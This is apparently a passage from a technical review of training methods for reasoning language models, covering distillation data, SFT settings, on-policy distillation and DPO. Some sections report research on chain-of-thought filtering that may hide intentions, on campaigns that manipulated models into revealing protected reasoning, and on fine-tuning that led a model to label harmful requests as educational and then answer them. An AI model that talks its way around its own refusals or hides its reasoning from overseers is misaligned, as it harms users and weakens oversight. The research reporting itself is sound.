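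Training examples with wrong answers may do little harm because their reasoning is still useful. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which disrupting the structure of a reasoning trace hurt the student model more than corrupting its content. It also cites evidence that keeping mistaken steps can help a model learn to check its work and backtrack. Other work in the survey improved results by selecting traces whose steps are relevant and follow from one another, qualities that a check on the final answer can't measure. These findings all concern accuracy on tests. A developer who wants people to be able to rely on the written reasoning has a separate reason to remove faulty steps.

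Filtering for style more directly affects what users eventually read. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek filtered about 800,000 of R1's traces for readability as well as correctness before using them to train smaller Qwen and Llama models. A student trained this way writes readable reasoning even before it is rewarded for doing so. If a developer also discards every trace in which the teacher considers doing something objectionable, the student learns not to write such thoughts down, though it may still act on them. Its chain of thought may then seem agreeable only because of the filter. A later section discusses whether this kind of training makes written reasoning less faithful.

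Tidying reasoning traces can also make them worse for training. When Guha and colleagues removed mathematics answers with long paragraphs, the student model averaged 5.7 on coding tests, compared with 14.9 for random selection. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) exploited this effect. It removed a model's self-talk and reordered its intermediate conclusions, which kept the information for human readers but consistently disrupted the training of students on the result. Students seem to learn partly from the false starts and asides that make a trace tiresome to read. Filtering by language did less harm, since removing non-English answers lowered the score by only half a point.

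It is less clear whether the political filter was necessary. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) studied DeepSeek V4 Flash, which showed much more censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. Student models trained on its outputs about finance did not pick up the censorship. But finance questions rarely touch on politics, whereas Olmo 3's teachers also answered general chat prompts.

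### Mixing the categories

To decide what to include, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3. They then trained others on the same base plus up to 100,000 examples from one further source. Some of the results were:

| Training set | Average of nine tests | IFEval (instructions) | AlpacaEval (chat) | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
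| Base | 39.2 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 74.6 | 35.4 |
| Base + persona instructions | 45.9 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 74.5 | 25.0 |
| Base + general chat | 44.2 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 74.0 | 28.7 |
| Base + multilingual | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 74.0 | 30.5 |
| Base + safety | 40.9 | 40.9 | 33.0 | 74.2 | 31.7 |
| Base + SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 82.0 | 39.6 |

The persona data nearly doubled the score for following instructions but lowered the HumanEval score by more than ten points. The score on MBPP, another coding test, barely changed, so the loss may not extend to programming in general. Only SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of verified reasoning examples, raised the scores on every test.

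Olmo 3's developers found that each source helped on at least one test, so they included every source in the final mix. Differences in scope explain some of the apparent conflict with the OpenThoughts result on mixing. Guha and colleagues chose among sources of the same kind of question and measured only mathematics, code and science. Olmo 3 was also meant to chat and follow instructions, and the base examples did little to improve those skills.

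These experiments are a rough guide to how much of each source to include. Adding a source also made the training set larger, so some of the gains may come from the extra data. The developers ran the experiments on an older Olmo 2 checkpoint, and the final set is more than ten times the size of any trial mix.

### Removing test questions

Public prompt collections overlap with public tests, so Olmo 3's developers searched their training data for test questions by looking for shared runs of eight tokens. If at least half of the runs in a test question also appeared in a training example, they removed the example. A 40-token question contains 33 such runs, so 17 matches would lead to removal. To avoid false matches, they ignored stock phrases and, in mathematics, runs made up mostly of single characters.

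The method catches copies and near-copies but misses reworded questions, because changing one token in every eight breaks every matching run. It also doesn't stop a developer who compares hundreds of recipes on the same tests from ending up with one that suits those tests.

Guha and colleagues guarded against this by setting four tests aside until they had finished. On AIME 2025, one of the four, their OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3, against 38.0 for DeepSeek's distilled model of similar size. On another, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 10.2, slightly below the 12.7 scored by the model they started from.

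### Large sets and small curated ones

The s1 and LIMO datasets, both from 2025, are far smaller than Olmo 3's set of two million examples and consist of difficult, high-quality questions picked by hand. Yu and colleagues cite both as evidence that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to bring out reasoning in a model, and in one extreme case ten were enough.

Guha and colleagues compared the approaches by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The model scored higher on tests of mathematics, code and science when trained on OpenThoughts3 than when trained on LIMO or s1.1, a later version of s1. Scores also kept rising as the OpenThoughts3 set grew. Trained on all 1.2 million examples, the model averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 24.0 before training.

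So a small set can get a model reasoning at length, but a larger one can improve its reasoning considerably more. A person can read all of a small set, however, which is an advantage that test scores don't measure. Yu and colleagues report that weak models struggle to learn from long traces, so a thousand examples that are enough for a strong model may not be enough for a small one. The next section covers how far the resulting skill carries over to new kinds of problem.

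### Who can obtain reasoning traces

All of this depends on teacher models whose reasoning is visible, and the leading US laboratories have largely stopped showing it. OpenAI gives users a summary instead. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment on how much difference this makes. OpenAI trained two copies of one model on the same teacher's programming and defensive security work, one on the full traces and the other on the summaries that users see. Both copies then went through a small amount of reinforcement learning.

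*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the scores. With the largest reasoning budget, the student trained on full traces scored 36.0 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2. On SEC-bench Pro, the scores were 38.4 and 30.6. But when OpenAI limited the reasoning to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0 against 13.6. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at greater length than the limit allowed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that traces need protecting, and it tested only one student model. Still, the result fits the other evidence that much of a trace's value for training lies in its details.

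OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning. The company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. OpenAI has since tightened its defenses. In its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

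The laboratories give safety as one reason for these restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that copying a model's capabilities without its safeguards raises the risk of misuse. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that hiding the reasoning also creates a safety risk, because the first sign that an automated process is going wrong often appears in the chain of thought.

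In practice, this limits developers of open models to teachers that publish their reasoning, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The restrictions now cover other steps too. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI policy in force since November 20, 2026 bans using its models to write training data, grade responses or filter datasets for a model meant to replace its own. The Olmo team had used GPT-4.1 to write test cases, and the OpenThoughts team had used GPT-4o-mini to pick out hard questions. Developers repeating either recipe today would have to check whether their model counts as a replacement, or use an open model for those steps.

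## Fine-tuning on reasoning examples and what the model learns

Once a developer has a set of reasoning traces, they still have to choose how to train the model on them, and a poor choice can make good data seem useless. Researchers disagree about whether SFT teaches a model to reason or only to memorize examples, and the length of the training run explains part of that disagreement.

### Settings for the training run

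Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested many of these choices on one setup. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces that reached the correct answer. They computed the loss on all response tokens but not on the prompt.

A long reasoning trace can outweigh its short answer in the training loss. One method that Yu and colleagues describe leaves the trace out of the loss and trains only on the answer. Other methods give each token its own weight. These weights are difficult to set because a token to which the model assigns low probability may be a hard reasoning step or just noise. Favoring probable tokens also weakens the training signal from unfamiliar facts.

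**Sequence length.** Ren and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens. A developer has to drop longer traces or cut them off. Cut-off traces don't train the model to finish, so its responses may run to the limit without giving an answer. A higher limit avoids this but takes more memory.

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and training on long reasoning traces seems to require several. In one comparison, two runs each made 640 updates of 32 examples each. The run that went through 2,500 examples eight times scored 61.7 on AIME 2024, while the run that went through 20,000 examples once scored 48.0.

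The learning rate sets the size of each update. After one epoch, the model scored 28.7 on AIME 2024 at a rate of 0.00001 and 44.3 at 0.00005. The lower rate also harmed instruction following more. Training at a constant rate of 0.0001 for 16 epochs lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics, and made responses longer again. Yu and colleagues cite other work in which smaller rates better balanced performance on trained and untrained tasks, so developers have to tune the rate for each model and dataset.

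A developer can also avoid changing most of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank (inner dimension) of 64, $B$ and $A$ together contain 640,000. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this rank to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces. LoRA scored 86.6 on MATH-500 and 56.2 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 87.8 and 57.9 for full training, and both methods scored 33.3 on AIME 2024. The LoRA run used a learning rate ten times higher than full training did. Earlier work had found LoRA much weaker than full training on tasks that require new knowledge, so its success here suggests that the model was mostly learning how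 to work through problems.

Some developers average the weights of several checkpoints. Limite 1B Violetto was merged this way after training on very long traces. The merged model can keep some of the strengths of each checkpoint, and it takes no more compute to run than a single model. But if the checkpoints' weights have moved far apart, the merged model can be worse than any of them, so it needs its own tests.

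### Whether SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was tested on using "left" and "right" instead.

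In the text version of the card game, accuracy under the new rule started at 11.5%. More SFT lowered it to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. In navigation, SFT lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it from the same starting point to 91.8%. The SFT model probably kept giving compass directions, which would make almost every step wrong.

The result is striking but narrow. The RL runs started from a model already trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize its output format. During RL, the model also revised its answers after feedback from a checker. Ren and colleagues point out that the SFT examples lacked the long chains of thought that developers of reasoning models use.

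### The dip and the recovery

Ren and colleagues first reproduced the pessimistic finding. After one epoch on long mathematics traces, their model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. They then continued for eight epochs. These scores are averages over three runs:

| Updates | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | Tokens per LiveCodeBench response |
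|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

After 20 updates, the coding score had dropped by more than half. It ended 17 points above where it started, although the training set contained only mathematics. A developer who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that the training harmed instruction following.

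The last column helps explain the curve. The model learns to match the length of the traces before it learns to use their steps. On one geometry problem, the checkpoint from update 40 derived an equation it could not solve, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. The final checkpoint made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, got a different result with a second method, and went back to correct the mistake. Response length is therefore an easy warning sign to check. If it is still near its peak, the run has probably not gone on long enough.

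The recovery also depends on the data. When Ren and colleagues removed the thinking from the traces and kept the written solutions, the final coding score was 40.3. Short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, lowered the score to 20.4. Traces from Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by simple arithmetic, raised it to 43.8 and the MATH-500 score from 77.8 to 91.5. The game contains almost no mathematical knowledge, so the model must have gained from the searching and checking in the traces.

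The results also depend on the base model. Training on Countdown traces barely improved the mathematics scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was initially weaker at mathematics, though it raised the model's coding score from 17.6 to 22.1. Granite-4.1-8B's coding score fell from 7.8 to 0.2 and then rose to 43.8, but its instruction-following score dropped from 55.2 to 42.3 overall. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the full mathematics traces, dropped from 58.9 to 56.2 on MATH-500, and its coding responses still averaged about 29,000 tokens at the end of training. However, it gained nearly 12 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

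Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same mathematics problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored 66.0 on AIME 2024, and the better GRPO run scored 19.7. This shows that RL has no automatic advantage, but it doesn't show that SFT is better in general, because SFT benefited from a strong teacher's traces and the two methods used different amounts of compute.

These results weaken the slogan but don't refute the experiment behind it. Chu and colleagues tested whether a model could follow a changed rule in a familiar task, while Ren and colleagues tested whether training on one subject helped with others, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which SFT on chains of thought with varied prompts generalized better than RL, which suggests that part of the problem is training on a single fixed set of instructions. In another study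 they cite, performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues found. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed number of epochs and has to keep testing on tasks outside the training set.

### A cost to safety

Fine-tuning on the same mathematics traces made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The share of responses that fully complied rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after. Training on the same problems and solutions without the thinking traces raised it only to 23.3%, so the traces caused most of the increase.

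Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, it tended to mention the danger, describe the request as educational or hypothetical, and then answer it. A phrase-counting program found this pattern in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on long traces teaches the model to look for a way around any obstacle, including its own refusal. The phrase counts fit that explanation but can't establish what happens inside the model.

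### What the model copies from a trace

If traces from an arithmetic game can improve a model's programming, the model may be learning how the reasoning is organized more than what it says. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this by damaging traces in different ways. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, altered one aspect at a time, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version:

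| Traces used for training | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Intact, with correct answers | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

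The model kept more than half of its improvement from fine-tuning when 70% of the digits in the training examples were replaced, which turned much of the arithmetic into nonsense. It lost the improvement when the steps were shuffled, even though each step was still readable. The order of the steps, and the way one leads to the next, therefore mattered more than whether each was correct.

Words associated with reflection mattered little to how well the model reasoned. When it was trained on another version of the examples, with two thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

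The collapse to 2.7 shows that there is a limit to how much content a trace can lose. The student was also a capable 32-billion-parameter model that could already do arithmetic, so it had little to learn from the digits. False steps might do more harm to a model that lacks the underlying knowledge.

### When a strong teacher is the wrong teacher

Small models often fail to learn the organization that makes long traces useful. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions came from a reasoning model that wrote long chains of thought, and the other from an ordinary model of the same size that wrote short ones. The average scores on five mathematics tests for the Qwen2.5 students were:

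| Student's parameters | After long traces | After short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The size of the teacher had a similar but weaker effect. The 0.5-billion-parameter student did better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter student did 6.6 points better with the larger teacher. Specialization narrowed the gap, since a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model did much better with long traces than a general model of the same size.

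Li, Yue and colleagues trained for only two epochs, so some of their small students may have been in the dip that Ren and colleagues later described. Short training can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-1.7B still did poorly after eight epochs. On one number problem it found the right candidates early and then repeated that it should check them, dozens of times, until it ran out of tokens.

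The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long trace for every four short ones, better than when trained on either kind alone.

### The limits of imitation

During SFT, the student predicts each token from the teacher's flawless text. When generating its own answers, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. A small error can lead it into a situation that no example covered, where further errors are more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that this problem of compounding errors is well known in robots and other systems trained to copy an expert.

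They also show how SFT looks when written as a form of RL. Let $y^*$ be the example response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model writes $y$ in reply to prompt $x$. Leaving aside the division by length, SFT moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

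The fraction takes the place of the reward. It is zero for everything except an exact copy of the example, so a correct solution by another route gets no reward. Because the probability is in the denominator, the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability get the largest weight. One proposed remedy multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, which counteracts the division.

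Too much imitation can also leave later RL with less to learn from. GRPO learns only when some responses to a problem score higher than others. If SFT has made the model write nearly the same solution every time, the responses all succeed or all fail. Yu and colleagues report several studies in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL than later ones, even when the later ones scored higher before RL. A later section covers the loss of variety in ordinary use.

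So how long to train depends on what comes next. A model that will receive only SFT should train past the dip, while one that will go on to RL may do better with an earlier checkpoint. Yu and colleagues cite a proposal to choose that checkpoint by the loss on held-out examples or by whether the model can solve a problem at least once in many attempts. They also mention that bugs in training software explained some of the reported gains of more complicated methods over plain SFT followed by RL. RL isn't the only way past the limit either. Olmo 3 still improved with preference pairs at a point where more imitation hurt it.

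### Training on the model's own attempts

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use to merge their experts, deals with compounding errors directly. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss in its general form, which compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\right].$$

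Here $y_{<i}$ is what the student has written before position $i$, $N$ is the length of the response, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The important difference from SFT is that the student wrote $y$, so if it has made a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there. The signal given earlier compares only the probabilities of the token actually written, and it estimates one version of this loss with less compute.

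Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that on-policy distillation matches RL on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost, repeating a result from Qwen3. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* puts the compute at roughly a tenth of what RL needs. The method can also pass on a style of reasoning. In an experiment described in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student model learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without any reward for correct answers and maintained its performance.

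On-policy distillation is still imitation. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out that the best possible solution to the on-policy objective is the teacher, so the loss does not reward the student for surpassing it. A poor match between teacher and student also remains a problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger teacher that failed completely where a weaker one succeeded. It finds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have learned something the student's own training did not cover. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teachers that were easiest to copy produced fast early progress and then a plateau.

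Correcting one token at a time is poorly suited to reasoning errors, which often develop gradually. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, found that at about 30% of the tokens with the highest loss, the models differed mostly in wording. When they used the next stretch of text to find real disagreements and spread the correction over several tokens, average accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.2%.

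The teacher's token probabilities are often unavailable, especially from closed models. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) needs only the teacher's written trace. A copy of the student reads the trace and then scores attempts by the original student, which has not seen it, while an automatic check determines which attempts failed. In models that already reason at length, similar training on the scores of a copy with extra information has cut accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms.

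Step-wise supervised reinforcement learning uses a teacher's solution as a series of small targets. In Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the model receives a problem and the first few steps of the solution. It writes some private reasoning and then its own next step. The reward is the similarity between that step and the teacher's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the length of the text they share. If the steps are 20 and 30 characters long and have 20 matching characters, the reward is 0.8. A response in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then reinforces the better attempts, so the model can learn from a problem that it never solves completely. The private reasoning doesn't count toward the reward, which leaves the model free to develop its own way of thinking.

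Deng and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 hard problems. The averages over competition mathematics tests were:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on full traces | 16.6 |
| RL on final answers | 24.5 |
| SFT on solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| Step-wise training | 27.6 |
| Step-wise training, then RL | 28.3 |

SFT made the model worse here, and later RL recovered very little of the loss. Based on the other studies, we would expect trouble with a small dataset and a modest student, so this result is weaker evidence about SFT on a large dataset with a strong base model. The step-wise method improved on the original model by only 3.0 points, or 3.7 with RL afterwards. It did relatively better on software repair, where it fixed 14.8% of problems when given the right files, compared with 8.4% for a model trained with SFT. The method needs solutions that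 divide cleanly into steps and a student that can already produce sensible attempts. Because the reward measures overlap with the teacher's text, a valid step that differs from the teacher's can score badly.

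## Training on pairs of better and worse reasoning

SFT gives a model one response to copy. A preference pair adds a second, worse response to the same prompt, so the model can learn from the difference between them. Developers usually train on pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to write new responses during training, so it is much simpler to run than RLHF. But it was introduced when most models answered directly, and reasoning traces of ten thousand tokens cause problems that short replies do not.

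### From a reward to a loss

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, this means finding the model $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the checkpoint from SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. A loss on pairs follows in four steps:

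1. The best possible model has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
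3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel.
4. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the ideal one, and training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable.

Let $h(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which compares how likely the response is now with how likely it was before training:

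$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The logarithms are natural ones, and $h(y)$ is positive if training has made the response more likely. For one pair, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the better response has a log-ratio of +10, and the worse one has a log-ratio of −5. A log-ratio of +10 means the whole response is about 22,000 times as likely as before training, which over 200 tokens is an average increase of only about 5% per token. The scaled margin is $0.1 \times (10 - (-5)) = 1.5$. The implied probability of preferring the better response is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82, and the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so this probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The strength of each update is proportional to one minus the implied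 probability, so this pair's updates are now about a third as strong as at the start (0.18 against 0.5).

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If the log-ratios were −5 and −20, the loss would still be 0.20, even though the better response had become less likely. This happens in practice. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that DPO lowers the probability of worse responses faster than it raises that of better ones. A common remedy is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, which falls as the better response becomes more likely. *ChainPrune* (2026) adds this term when it uses pairs to shorten reasoning traces, to keep the model from becoming too terse or leaving its reasoning incomplete.

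### The problem with long traces

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token of a 10,000-token trace 1% more likely, each token adds about 0.01 and the log-ratio is about 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the worse response unchanged, the margin is 10 and the implied preference is 0.99995. The loss is then about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no further influence on training, even though the model has barely changed.

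The loss can also fall simply because the better trace is longer. Suppose the better trace has 10,000 tokens, the worse one has 5,000, and training makes every token in both 1% more likely. The log-ratios are then 100 and 50, the margin is 5, and the loss falls to 0.007, but the model has learned nothing about what makes one trace better. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes how this often leads DPO to favor unnecessarily long, lower-quality responses.

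Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y^+)}{|y^+|} - \frac{h(y^-)}{|y^-|}\right]\right).$$

The margin now depends on the average change per token. Ettinger and colleagues used this version for Olmo 3, with $\beta$ set to 5. In the example above, both averages are 0.01, so the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.69. If the average rises by 0.01 in the better trace and falls by 0.01 in the worse one, the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64, so the model can still learn a lot from the pair.

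But normalization doesn't identify which tokens matter. If only one step of a hundred-step trace is wrong, the loss still lowers the probability of all hundred. Some ways of making pairs avoid this.

### Ways of making the pairs

| Better response | Worse response | What the method needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one a person prefers | The other one | Paid readers | Slow, costly and noisy, especially for long traces |
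| One with a correct answer | One with a wrong answer | Problems with known answers | Penalizes good steps in failed attempts |
| A correct next step | A faulty next step | A way to judge single steps | Requires a judge, a search or many extra samples |
| One from a strong model | One from a weak model | Two models with visible reasoning | Some labels are wrong, and the gap includes style and length |

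Human labels suit short replies better than long reasoning, because a person comparing two traces might have to read twenty thousand tokens of calculation and false starts. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, compare only the final answers for this reason, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 with a reward model. Training still changes the trace, even though the labels cover only the answer.

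When problems have known answers, a program can label the responses. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) samples several responses to each problem, pairs those that reach the correct answer with those that don't, and trains with DPO plus an SFT term. It then repeats the process with the improved model, which makes up for ordinary DPO's inability to discover better responses than those already in its dataset. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes the approach as part of a method for teaching legal reasoning to small models.

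Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares responses at the step where the reasoning first goes wrong. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that both members of a pair share the problem and the correct steps $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$. One continues with a correct step $s_k^+$ and the other with a faulty step $s_k^-$. The loss has the same form as before, but it compares only the probabilities of those two steps, given the problem and the shared steps. Training therefore does not penalize the correct steps before the mistake.

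According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), developers have used stronger language models, tree searches and process reward models, which score individual steps, to find faulty steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels a step by sampling at least eight completions from that point and checking whether the step is consistent with a correct final answer. This takes a lot of compute for long traces and works best when the text divides clearly into steps, but the reasoning of current models often wanders and doesn't divide that way.

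Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, got their labels from a search instead. At each step, the model generated ten possible continuations and judged whether each was likely to help. The search kept the best five and continued until it reached an answer. In each training pair, the better step came from the final path and the worse one was a rejected alternative from the same point. The method needed no known answers or human labels. On seven datasets of factual questions, fact checking and arithmetic, it improved accuracy by up to 4.3% on average over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The trained models did about as well as models that ran the full search for every question, which took more than 50 times as long.

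A worse step can also be made deliberately. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, took human solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems and replaced the digits in each step at random. They first trained Falcon2-11B on the original steps, then used DPO to make it prefer them to the corrupted ones:

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
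| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| SFT | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |

The AQuA result is less impressive than it looks, because the trained model answered only nine more of the 254 test questions correctly than the starting model did. The training examples came from the same collection as the GSM8K test, yet SFT raised the score on that test by less than one point. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained a model to imitate traces with random digits, it learned despite the errors. Training on pairs depends on the errors, because the better and worse steps differ in little else.

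These 2024 experiments used models that wrote a few short steps, so their gains may not carry over to current reasoning models. *GPO* (2025) provides more recent support. It builds pairs at the steps that most affect the outcome, and it outperformed ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points.

### Learning from two imperfect responses

Preference pairs can be made by matching a strong model's response with a weak model's and assuming the strong model's is better, without checking. The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues is that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes.

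They first tested this on something easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

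SFT made the model more like the examples, while DPO amplified the difference between the better and worse examples, taking the model far beyond either until it turned nearly every word into a heading. This is useful when the difference is one we want to amplify, but if the better responses are also consistently longer or agree more with the user, the model can exaggerate that too.

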